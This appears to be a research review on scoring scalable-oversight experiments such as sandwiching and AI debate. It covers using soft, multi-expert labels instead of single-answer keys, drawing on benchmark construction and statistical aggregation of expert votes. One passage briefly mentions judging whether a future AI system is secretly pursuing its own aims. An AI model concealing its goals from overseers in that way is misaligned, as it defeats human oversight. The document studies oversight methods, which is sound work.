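# Scoring overseers against probabilistic or soft expert labels

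## How oversight experiments are scored, and why one answer key can fall short

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may know more than the people who check their work. Researchers study it through oversight experiments, in which an overseer (a person, a weaker AI model, or a human-AI team) uses an oversight protocol, such as a debate between two AI systems, to judge answers it could not reliably judge alone. The researchers then count the correct judgements, usually against a hard key, which counts one answer per item as correct and every other answer as wrong.

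Qualified experts often disagree about the right answer. Instead of a hard key, which gives each item one correct answer, researchers can use soft labels. A soft label is a probability distribution over an item's possible answers, built from several experts' answers or stated confidences. Oversight researchers have hardly used them, and most of the evidence on how soft labels work comes from medical testing, medical imaging, language annotation and forecasting.

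### A non-expert, a model and an expert

Ajeya Cotra proposed the standard design for oversight experiments in 2021 under the name sandwiching, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave it a first trial in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The experimenters pick a task at which a model does better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the results at the end. In Cotra's illustration, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook, and clinicians then check how well they did. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design, defining a protocol's effect as the gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision.

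In their own trial, however, Bowman and colleagues replaced expert graders with the published answers to multiple-choice questions from two existing test sets, MMLU and QuALITY, a shortcut they called "labels in place of experts". MMLU is a large collection of exam questions. QuALITY tests comprehension of long stories and articles, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the text. On MMLU, people alone got 57% right, the best model condition 66%, and people working with the model 75%. On QuALITY the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%.

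Those numbers come from a 2022 model and a small sample (four participants per task), and they have not held up as a general rule. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two follow-up studies in which the groups with assistance protocols showed no overall advantage, at least where the model was already highly accurate. Most later experiments have kept the shortcut that Bowman and colleagues listed among their limitations, which was to stay within the "relatively unrealistic setting of unambiguous multiple-choice questions".

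### One claim, from question to score

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, for example, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the pandemic and half held sceptical ones. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks do. The judge first marks the claim true or false and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of the model GPT-4o then argue opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge can question either. At the end, the judge marks the claim again, with a new confidence and a written reason. A session scores 1 if the final mark matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, and accuracy is the average over all sessions.

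The answer key came from CheckCOVID, a collection of claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Rahman and colleagues used a language model to screen the claims for several criteria, including whether reliable sources could settle them, and then picked 121 by hand. Across 448 debate sessions, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. In another 448 sessions, a single AI adviser argued for one side, which was the right side half the time, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The ten-point difference in final accuracy comes mainly from the mainstream judges, who did 15.2 points better with debate than with the single adviser. The sceptics did 4.7 points better, which could be chance. The researchers also scored the judges' stated confidence using the Brier score (the squared distance between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better), and debate again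 did better, with 0.231 against 0.335. Both measures use the same true-or-false key, so any error in the key affects both.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study of the same kind, with 507 human participants and several model judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten technical subjects such as black-hole imaging and nuclear fusion. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while a single adviser produced no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Results for the model judges were mixed. With no beliefs planted in its instructions, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. The best human result, 65.3%, came from pooling several judges' votes and weighting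 them by confidence. The experiment therefore combined several overseers' opinions on each item, but still scored them against a single statement keyed as true.

Carro and colleagues drew the true statements from sources such as NASA material, wrote the false ones to match, and had no domain expert check either. The lack of checking shows in some of the statements. For example, they marked as true that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, but the ban covered supersonic flight over land, and Concorde kept serving New York until 2003. An aviation historian would probably still prefer that statement to its false partner, but with less than full confidence, which a hard key can't record.

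Other recent work scores oversight the same way. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI systems look for the crux of their disagreement instead of arguing fixed sides. They summarize the benefit with one measure, the share of items that non-expert models judged correctly, which was 62.1% with their method and 49.2% with standard debate. Even a protocol that relies on several specialists can assume a single correct answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), specialists who cannot name the right option rule out a wrong one, and the mathematics assumes that each item has exactly one correct label.

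### Why experimenters choose settled questions, and what it costs

Carro and colleagues explain that topics on which people hold strong views often lack an objective answer, and without one the experimenter cannot tell whether a judge has improved. If a debate shifted opinions on a political question, the shift would not show better judgement, so it would not be evidence of a better signal for training models to be truthful. Carro and colleagues name one exception among debate experiments, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers. It used subjective questions and measured how persuasive the debaters were, given the debaters' own prior beliefs, instead of how accurate the judges were.

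This seems right for questions of taste or politics. It is less convincing for questions that have a true answer, or at least better and worse answers, but on which specialists currently differ, such as a diagnosis from ambiguous symptoms or the reading of an odd experimental result. A contested item is one on which qualified experts, answering independently, give different answers. The experts' answers to a contested item carry some information, even though no single answer is authoritative enough to serve as the answer key.

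Contested items matter because much of the work that people hope to oversee is also contested. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute about plans to hand AI safety research to AI agents, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. They argue that safety research is full of fuzzy tasks because nobody can safely deploy a dangerous system to see what it does. Researchers have to work from indirect evidence, so someone must judge, for example, how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about whether the next system is secretly pursuing its own aims.

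Protocols such as debate are supposed to help by breaking a hard judgement into easier pieces. Bowkis and colleagues object that existing protocols assume one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly, when experts will still disagree on some pieces. They still think the breakdown is useful if every piece is easier than the whole. Whether that holds is an open question, and an experiment that uses only items with settled answers cannot resolve it. Such an experiment would also fail to detect a protocol that works well where the answer is clear but makes overseers firmly confident in one side where experts are split.

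When Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments of their own, they return to sandwiching, using tasks that a domain expert can judge easily and a non-expert cannot, with the expert's evaluation as ground truth. This is a sensible place to start, because nobody can check a protocol without some known answers, but it does not address the contested cases.

### How several answers become one key

Some question sets that oversight researchers borrow, such as QuALITY, began with several people's answers to each question. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) paid a writer to compose each QuALITY question, then had three or five other people read the whole text and answer it. The key is the majority vote of the writer and these validators. A question stayed in the set only if some answer had more than half the votes and most validators thought the question answerable and unambiguous; 6,737 of 7,620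 questions passed. The key differs from the writer's intended answer on about 4% of the original questions. Because the key records only the winning answer, it doesn't distinguish a question that split its six voters four to two from one on which all six agreed.

Pang and colleagues do list every validator's answer beside the key in the training and development data, so anyone could rebuild a distribution of answers for each question. However, the validators were crowd workers, not specialists, though they were well informed because they had read the story. The data also no longer include the most divided questions.

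GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, instead uses the question writer's own answer as the key. Two other experts in the field then try each question to check the writer's answer. The main set has 448 four-option questions, on which skilled non-experts with web access scored only 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, a post on an NYU site by one of GPQA's makers, reports that the checking experts matched the writer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the remaining cases, they acknowledged or described a mistake of their own, which raises the agreement to 74%. Up to 26% of the questions originally collected may therefore be faulty or ambiguous, though some of these disagreements may come from mistakes the experts didn't notice.

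The widely used Diamond subset contains 198 questions for which both checking experts matched the writer's answer, or one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. The post gives a range of 74% to 100% for the share of these questions that are sound, with a guess that the true share is near the top. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, and the company has stopped running the test on new models. The guess matters more now than it did when the post was written, because when scores are this high, a few doubtful answer keys can decide which of two systems looks better.

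### The nearest thing to a multi-expert standard

No oversight experiment that kept several expert answers per item and scored overseers against all of them has turned up so far, though one may exist. The closest match is *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a group of data sets made for oversight experiments. Recchia and colleagues took 319 medical exam questions, mostly ones that a GPT-4 model had got wrong, and had two clinicians answer each without seeing the key. On 97 of them, neither clinician gave the keyed answer. The researchers could not tell whether these questions were hard, the key was wrong, or the mostly UK-based clinicians were following different standards of practice from the American exam. They marked the 97 as unreliable and reported results only for the other 222.

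The two clinicians also disagreed on almost half of the 222 "reliable" questions. The first matched the key on 52% of all 319 questions and the second on about 54%. Since both missed it on 97 questions, both matched it on only about 116. On the remaining 106 or so reliable questions, one clinician matched the key and the other chose a different answer. These figures are inflated because the questions were selected to be hard, so they don't show how often clinicians disagree in medicine generally. They do show how much disagreement a single-answer key can hide, even after a careful clean-up.

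Elsewhere in the same collection, reviewers checked each sentence of AI-written arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. When only one reviewer objected to a sentence, Recchia and colleagues labelled it "ambiguous" and kept it, as they did with 890 of 4,843 sentences (about 18%). The label records that reviewers disagreed, but two or three reviewers are too few to show much about how opinion is distributed.

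Outside oversight research, *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) compares two AI judges with each member of an expert panel in turn. The judges agreed with the experts somewhat better than the experts agreed with one another (0.59 and 0.55 against 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance). The researchers decline to call the judges superior. Their test gets easier to pass the more the panel disagrees, and anyone who replaces a single answer key with a panel faces the same problem.

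### Ten experts, four options

An invented example makes the alternatives easier to compare. Ten qualified experts independently answer an item with four options, A to D. Six choose A, three choose B, one chooses C and nobody chooses D.

If six of ten experts choose A, a majority rule like QuALITY's makes A the key. Now suppose the question writer holds A and two of the ten experts check the item. Leaving aside the allowance for demonstrable mistakes, a rule like GPQA Diamond's keeps the item only if both choose A. The probability of that is 6/10 × 5/9, or one in three, so the item is usually discarded. The *FindTheFlaws* rule for medical questions would usually keep it, because only one of the two needs to choose A, and the chance that neither does is 4/10 × 3/9, about 13%. The same split in expert opinion can therefore leave the item in the dataset with A as its key or remove it, depending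 on the rule.

If the item stays in with A as its key, an overseer who picks B scores zero, and so does one who picks D, which no expert chose. A protocol that moved every overseer from D to B would show no gain on this item. The vote shares (0.6 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.1 for C and 0 for D) distinguish B from D, although the counts alone do not show whether the three votes for B are errors or a defensible reading of the question.

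## What a soft label stands for

The vote shares in the invented item (0.6 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.1 for C and 0 for D) can mean at least four things. An overseer who picked B did well under some of these meanings and badly under others.

### Four readings of the same numbers

A soft label can give the probability that each answer is true, given the expert panel's answers. Exactly one answer is true, but nobody knows for certain which, and q(B) is the probability that it is B. An overseer does well by picking the answer most likely to be true. If the label is calibrated, about 30% of the many answers given a probability of 0.3 turn out to be true, and an overseer's average credit estimates how often they are right. Raw vote shares may not be calibrated, and turning them into probabilities takes further work.

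The numbers can also describe only expert opinion. In that case, q(B) is the fraction of all qualified experts who would choose B if asked independently. The panel is a small sample from that population. With ten experts, the standard error on A's share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 0.15. An overseer who picks B has a 30% chance of agreeing with an expert drawn at random. An overseer does well by choosing answers that many experts would choose, whether or not those experts are right.

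In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) found that language researchers interpret a model's probabilities as either disagreement among people or the model's own uncertainty, sometimes without making clear which. An even spread over the answers could mean that people would split evenly, or that nobody should trust the model on this question. They recommend representing the two separately.

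A single expert can be unsure too, and might put 0.6 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.1 on C. An overseer then does well by picking an answer that this expert thinks likely, so the score is only as good as the expert. One expert's doubt can produce the same label as a split panel, but either can occur without the other. If ten experts all hold exactly those probabilities and each votes for the answer they think most likely, all ten vote for A. Ten experts who are each certain but split six, three and one produce vote shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

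Finally, an item may have more than one acceptable answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, use the term "response set" for all the answers that a rater finds reasonable. Suppose nine of ten experts would accept either A or B. When they have to choose one, six write A and three write B, while the tenth expert accepts only C. The votes are the same as on a panel where six experts accept only A, three accept only B and one accepts only C. Yet 90% of the experts accept B on the first panel, and 30% on the second. The shares of experts who accept each answer need not add up to 1, because an expert can accept several. An overseer does well on such an item by picking any acceptable answer.

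Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from such votes alone, even if raters make no mistakes, unless the task is fully specified. A fully specified task has a separate option for every admissible combination of answers, such as a "maybe" that raters must choose when both yes and no are reasonable.

### Five hard cases

In a hypothetical item, ten experts calculate a dose of 15 mg per kg for a child who weighs 20 kg. Six answer 300 mg, three misplace a decimal point and answer 30 mg, and one answers 3,000 mg. The vote shares accurately reflect what the experts wrote, but anyone can check the arithmetic and see that 30 mg has zero probability of being right. Giving an overseer 0.3 for that answer rewards them for repeating a mistake, so this item should have a hard key. If six experts had made the slip instead of three, the wrong dose would even have the largest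 vote share.

An unresolved forecast also has one true answer, but nobody can look it up yet. Suppose the question is which of four drugs a regulator will approve first. The designer wants the probability that each answer is true. Votes are a poor estimate of it, because six experts can all pick A as the most likely answer while each gives it only a 35% chance. Asking the experts for probabilities gives a better estimate, and the outcome will help show whether those probabilities were good.

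An ambiguously worded question might ask for the usual dose of a drug without saying whether the patient is an adult or a child. Six experts assume an adult, three assume a child and answer B, and one assumes a patient with kidney disease. All ten may be right about the patient they imagined. The vote shares measure how experts read the question, and 0.3 is the wrong credit for B on any reading, because B is right for a child and wrong for an adult. The designer should rewrite the question or accept every answer that fits a reasonable reading.

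A different problem arises when experts come from two schools of medical practice. It may have affected *FindTheFlaws*, in which mostly UK-based clinicians answered American exam questions. Suppose British doctors usually start with one treatment and American doctors with another. Six Americans and three Britons produce shares of 0.6 for the American treatment and 0.3 for the British one, and recruiting six Britons and three Americans reverses the shares, though the patient is the same. Both answers are acceptable if the question is what a competent doctor might prescribe, but only one is right if the question is which treatment keeps more patients alive. In the second case, the votes are weaker evidence than they look, because doctors in the same school learned from the same guidelines.

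The last case is a question of values, such as whether a patient should prefer a shorter life with less pain. There may be a right answer, but no experimenter can put it in an answer key, and medical training gives doctors no special authority over it. The vote shares describe how doctors lean, so an overseer who sides with 30% of them has not been 30% accurate.

### Does disagreement measure irreducible ambiguity?

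Some researchers treat disagreement among experts as a direct measure of how ambiguous an item is. Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026) say in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* that inconsistency among expert annotators "directly reflects the irreducible ambiguity in the labeling task".

They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model has not learned, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise and ambiguity in the data, and more data cannot. For a yes-or-no question y about an image x, the law of total variance splits the total into these two parts:

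Var(y | x) = variance across models of E(y | x, model) + average across models of Var(y | x, model)

The first term is large when separately trained models give different probabilities. The second term, which stands for ambiguity, is the average of p(1 − p), where p is a model's probability of "yes". Khalin and colleagues estimate it by fine-tuning their models on the averaged votes of experts. A six-to-four split pushes p towards 0.6 and the ambiguity towards 0.24, while a unanimous vote pushes the ambiguity towards zero.

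Written out in full, the argument behind this step needs something like the following premises:

1. The experts all answered the same question from the same evidence.
2. They all had the knowledge needed to answer it.
3. They all gave a considered judgement, free of slips.
4. They all applied the same standard for what counts as each answer.
5. If such experts still differ, the evidence does not determine the answer.
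6. So their disagreement measures the ambiguity of the evidence, and more expertise would not remove it.

Even if a panel met the first four conditions, the conclusion would not follow. Suppose a scan leaves a 60% chance of cancer. Experts with the same evidence, knowledge and standards should all estimate about 60%, and if each votes for the more likely answer, the vote will be unanimous. An ambiguous scan splits a panel only when the experts also differ in some way, or guess. Ambiguity makes small differences between experts matter more, so a split is a reasonable sign of ambiguity, but the size of the split doesn't measure it. Uncertainty is also "irreducible" only relative to the evidence, since a biopsy might settle whether the patient has cancer when the scan can't.

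Khalin and colleagues report that their method beat the next best by 7% to 50% on four medical tasks. They tested how well the uncertainty estimates identified cases that a model should hand to a human. Expert disagreement would help identify those cases whatever its cause, because cases that are hard for people are often hard for models too. The results therefore support using the votes, but not the claim about what causes the disagreement.

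Real panels also break the first four conditions, and there is good evidence that annotators make slips. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had four annotators label 500 items in natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The annotators explained each label, and at least a month later they judged all the explanations, including their own, without names attached. By the annotators' own later judgement, 188 of the items (37.6%) contained an error.

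Disagreement that looks like real ambiguity can come from annotators' mistakes. For one item in the set used by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, annotators judged whether "newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each" implies that they can cost as much as $5. Two answered "neither", one "follows" and one "contradicts", but the last two rejected their own answers on review. Genuine variation remained across the whole set, where the average number of different labels per item fell only from 1.76 to 1.50 after the annotators had withdrawn their errors. Neither figure applies to ordinary data, because the researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed.

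Disagreement can also reflect missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied doctors who judged whether AI replies to health questions met written criteria. Other doctors had tagged many of the questions by type of uncertainty. Where information was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, the judges disagreed on 28.0% of cases. Where only the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. If disagreement measured irreducible ambiguity, it should have been higher where the medicine was uncertain.

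This is strong evidence against the simple version of the argument, but it has limits. About 94% of the cases had only two judges, and the tags explain about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The doctors also judged replies rather than making diagnoses, and two doctors can easily agree that a reply handled an unsettled question well. Judging replies may be more relevant to oversight experiments, though, since overseers also judge AI answers. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite an earlier study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time. Some of the disagreement between two pathologists would therefore appear even if one pathologist answered twice.

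### Experts who apply different standards

Careful, well-informed experts can still differ because they apply different standards. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected 3,109 scores from 27 experts on 307 product ideas for *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*. AI systems had generated the ideas from patents. The experts, who had at least five years' experience in their fields, scored six qualities, such as technical validity and market size, using a rubric that described each score level.

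Experts using the same rubric often disagreed in their scores. Hirota and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Many of the values were near zero and some were negative. In material chemistry, alpha was −0.28 for technical validity but 0.46 for innovativeness. Some experts were also stricter than others on average, especially about whether users needed the product and how large its market was.

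Low agreement alone could be noise. Hirota and colleagues argue that it is not, partly because experts agreed more about which ideas were in the better half. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because they measured it by the overlap between two experts' selections (ideas both chose divided by ideas either chose), and two people who each picked half the ideas at random would score about a third.

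Their experiment with AI judges is better evidence. A language model predicted an expert's scores after seeing nine example scores, either from the same expert or from others. If the experts had shared one standard and differed only through random slips, it should not have mattered whose scores the model saw. But on five of the six qualities, the model's predictions matched the expert's above-average ideas better when it had seen that expert's own scores. For technical validity, the overlap was 0.714 with the expert's own scores and 0.594 with other people's. Innovativeness was the exception, at 0.715 with the expert's own scores and 0.759 with other people's.

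In one case, an expert rated an idea for customising electronic medical records 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. When given that expert's history, the model also rated it 2, but when given a mixed history, it rated it 4. The model described the idea in much the same way both times and changed only how much novelty it required for a high score. When panel members differ like this, the soft label looks like doubt about the idea but depends heavily on who the experimenter recruited.

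### Noise or signal?

Researchers who build data sets of labelled language have argued about this for years, though their annotators are mostly crowd workers and students, not experts. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to errors such as lapses of attention. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be right. Some researchers try to remove the variation by taking a majority vote or dropping items that annotators label differently, while others keep it and train models on it. Plank favours keeping it, but says that distinguishing it from error is still an unsolved problem.

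Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target for training rather than a noisy estimate of it. Across three data sets, the average gap between predictions and the annotators' distributions was 32% smaller for classifiers trained on full distributions than for those trained on majority votes. Accuracy rose from 51.75% to 55.30% on one data set and showed no clear change on the other two.

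However, Singh and colleagues scored the language models against the annotators' answers, so those results show that the models predict annotators better, not that the annotators were right. The argument also depends heavily on the word "legitimately". One of their data sets consists of photographs, and they say that people might reasonably label an ambiguous animal as either a cat or a dog. That is a fair description of people's opinions, but the animal itself was either a cat or a dog.

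The case for keeping variation is strongest where the goal is to measure opinion. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that preserving variation should be an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) in preference data, where people say which of two AI answers they like better. They cite an analysis of two such data sets in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those were due purely to error. The argument is persuasive for preferences, but it doesn't justify keeping wrong answers to a dose calculation, and Xu and colleagues also treat errors separately.

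Other replies do not take one side for all tasks. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places tasks on a spectrum, from those where disagreement comes from mistakes and unclear guidelines to those that draw on personal beliefs. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not assume in advance that variation is noise or signal. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model to estimate each annotator's competence and find groups that consistently answer differently.

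A study of individual disagreements supports this mixed view. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) examined 300 labels that three crowd workers had given to pairs of sentences to describe how the second related to the first (for example, as its cause or as a contrast). They found that 35% of the labels matched another worker's, and attributed the rest to inherent ambiguity (31%), the mental difficulty of the task (15%), error (11%) and task design (8%).

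Ambiguity therefore accounts for a little under half of the labels that matched nobody else's. That share may be too high, because Yung and colleagues count missing context as ambiguity, and a longer extract could have supplied the context. They also warn that error and ambiguity are hard to separate. For instance, some workers seemed to choose "no relation" whenever they were unsure.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put these causes into one statistical framework, where a label depends on the item's shared meaning and difficulty, and on the annotator's own interpretation, stable habits and momentary lapses. When they applied it to the *VariErr NLI* data, they found consistent differences between annotators as well as difficult items, and concluded that the task fits individual truths better than one shared truth. This conclusion is tentative because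 there were only four annotators. They also caution that consistent disagreement does not prove that several answers are true, since annotators may share a shortcut or training, or one group may know more. The same caution applies to the business experts, because someone who is consistently strict about market size can still be wrong about it.

### Which meaning fits an item

If a soft label's probabilities come from only one expert, they describe that expert's uncertainty, whatever the item is, and the designer should treat them as evidence about the answer. Otherwise, the designer can usually work out what the label means by asking three questions about the item, in this order.

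1. Do the experts who disagree describe the question in the same way? If not, rewrite it or split it in two.
2. Could a check, an experiment or the passage of time show that one answer is right? If the check is practical now, do it and use a hard key. If not, the label should give the probability that each answer is true.
3. If nothing could show that, would the experts accept each other's answers as competent? If so, ask each of them to mark every answer they would accept, and score the overseer against those sets. If not, the item turns on standards or values. The label is a share of opinion, and the designer should report the score as agreement with a named group of experts, not as accuracy.

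## Building the label from votes and stated confidences

Suppose three experts all choose A over B. If the label estimates the share of all qualified experts who would choose A, a reasonable value is 0.80. If it estimates the probability that A is true, and each expert is independently right 80% of the time, the value is 0.98. The designer therefore has to decide what the label means before calculating it.

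### Vote shares and smoothing

The simplest label is the raw vote shares, but on a small panel these exaggerate agreement. If all three experts on a panel choose A over B, A gets a label of 1 and B gets 0, but three people are too few to show that no expert would choose B.

Smoothing corrects for this by adding a few imaginary votes to every answer. If an answer has c votes from N experts, there are K possible answers, and each receives α imaginary votes, the smoothed share is

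(c + α) / (N + Kα)

With two answers and α = 1, a vote of three to none gives the winning answer a probability of (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 0.80. This is the Bayesian estimate under a uniform prior, which treats every possible split of expert opinion as equally likely. In the invented item with ten experts and four options, votes of 6, 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.50, 0.29, 0.14 and 0.07. With α = 1/4, the probabilities are closer to the raw shares, at 0.57, 0.30, 0.11 and 0.02.

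Adding a fraction of an imaginary vote to each possible answer seems to work better than adding a full one. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used ChaosNLI, a natural language inference data set with labels from 100 crowd annotators per item. It trained models on labels built from only a few of those annotators, then measured how far the models' predictions were from the full distribution of 100 answers, using KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. With ten annotators, adding a third of a vote to each answer cut the divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, almost matching the 0.136 from training on all 100. With three annotators, adding a full vote to each answer raised it from 0.160 to 0.209. There were three possible answers, so the imaginary votes counted for as much as the real ones.

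Label smoothing, a machine-learning technique that softens a hard key without asking any experts, is useless for scoring overseers. It takes, say, 20% of the probability from the keyed answer and spreads it evenly over all the options, so every item gets the same amount of doubt. If each overseer's score on an item is the label's probability for the answer they choose, their overall scores are just their ordinary accuracy on a compressed scale, and their ranking doesn't change. Kohli found a similar limit in training. Models trained on smoothed labels were no better than models trained on hard labels at recognising which items divided people, while models trained on real vote distributions were clearly better.

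### Weighting votes by expert error rates

To turn votes into the probability that an answer is true, the designer needs to know how often experts make mistakes. The standard method is a model that the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. It assumes that each item has one true answer and gives each expert a table of error rates, which lists how often that expert gives each answer when a particular answer is true. The label is then

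q(k) ∝ (prior probability of k) × (product over experts of the probability that each would vote as they did if k were true)

If two answers, A and B, are equally likely before the vote and independent experts are each right 80% of the time, every vote for A multiplies the odds on A by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, and every vote for B divides them by 4. A vote of two to one for A has a margin of one, so the odds are 4 to 1 and the probability of A is 0.80. A vote of six to four has a margin of two, so the odds are 16 to 1 and the probability is 0.94. The vote shares for A are lower, at 0.67 and 0.60, and rank the two items in the opposite order.

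When experts differ in skill, the votes of the better ones count for more. A vote from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of the answer they chose by 9, while a vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. One 90% expert therefore outweighs five 60% experts who disagree, because 1.5⁵ is about 7.6.

If the experts have also answered questions with known answers, the designer can measure their error rates directly and later use them to help correct overseers' scores. Dawid and Skene's procedure works without known answers. It first treats the majority vote as the truth and estimates each expert's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to recalculate the labels, re-estimates the rates against the new labels, and repeats until the estimates barely change. The procedure needs many answers from each expert and a record of who gave which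 answer.

Another way to convert votes, common in language research, is softmax, in which each extra vote multiplies the odds on an answer by about 2.7. With two equally likely answers, this assumes that every expert is independently right 73% of the time, a figure that people who use softmax seldom defend. On the ten-expert item it produces 0.94 for A and 0.05 for B. Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, trained classifiers on vote shares, softmax labels, Dawid-Skene labels and labels from MACE, a model that estimates how often each annotator is answering carelessly. No method was best on all four of their language tasks. Softmax did well on judging whether one sentence supports another and badly on detecting toxic comments, while Dawid-Skene and MACE did the reverse. Blending the labels gave the most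 consistent results. The study tested how well the classifiers handled new kinds of text, so its results don't show which label is closest to the truth.

The Dawid-Skene model is the wrong tool when an item has no single true answer. Kohli applied it to two sets of chatbot conversations that large and diverse groups had rated as safe or unsafe. It gave one answer a probability above 0.99 on 92% of the items in one set and 98% in the other, although the raters had often disagreed. The model estimated that people recognise a safe conversation only 50% to 61% of the time, which is close to guessing, so it discounted the "safe" votes as mistakes. If the raters disagreed about values, the model treated a minority view as error. Kohli used the vote distribution as the reference for judging the model, and points out that the comparison therefore doesn't prove the raw votes were right either.

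### When experts make the same mistakes

The jump from 0.60 to 0.94 depends on the experts' errors being independent. If they are, only the margin of the vote matters, so a vote of 51 to 49 also implies 0.94. But 100 independent experts who are each right 80% of the time would split that evenly on fewer than one in ten billion items, so anyone who saw such a vote should conclude that the experts' errors were not independent.

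Suppose instead that 20% of the items contain a trap, such as an outdated guideline that most of the experts learned as students. Each expert is right only 40% of the time on those items and 90% of the time on the rest, which is still 80% overall.

| Votes for A and B | Vote share of A | Smoothed share (α = 1) | Probability of A, independent errors | Probability of A, shared traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
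| 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.38 |

When the items include traps, the majority answer in a six-to-four vote is more likely to be wrong than right. Experts who are right 90% of the time rarely split six to four. When they do, there is an 89% chance that the item is a trap, and the majority is usually wrong on traps. The Dawid-Skene procedure would not detect this, because it starts from the majority vote and lowers the estimated accuracy of anyone who disagrees with it.

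Real experts share errors. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, describe a 2018 study in which 20 ice sheet specialists estimated 16 quantities with known values. For each, they gave a median and a range that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. On one question, the true value was at or above the top of the range for 18 of the 20. Across the study, the choice of question explained 55% of the variation in where the true value fell within the experts' estimates, and the choice of expert explained less than 2%. If their errors had been independent, the question would have explained only about 5%. The specialists mostly went wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, and shared errors like these make a large panel less informative than its size suggests.

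Experts in an oversight experiment probably make correlated errors too, since they will often have read the same textbooks. Without items with settled answers on which to measure the correlation, 0.94 is best read as an upper limit for the six-to-four vote.

### Averaging stated confidences

If the experts state probabilities instead of voting, the simplest way to combine them is to average. If three experts give A probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the label for A is 0.67. Averaging the logarithms of their odds and converting back gives 0.71, because this method gives confident experts more influence.

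A label built from votes or stated confidences reflects the experts' overconfidence. Nane and Cooke analysed 6,761 estimates of quantities with known values, made by 526 experts in 49 studies. One true value in ten should have fallen outside the experts' 90% ranges. Instead, the true values clustered at the extreme ends of the estimates, so the ranges were too narrow.

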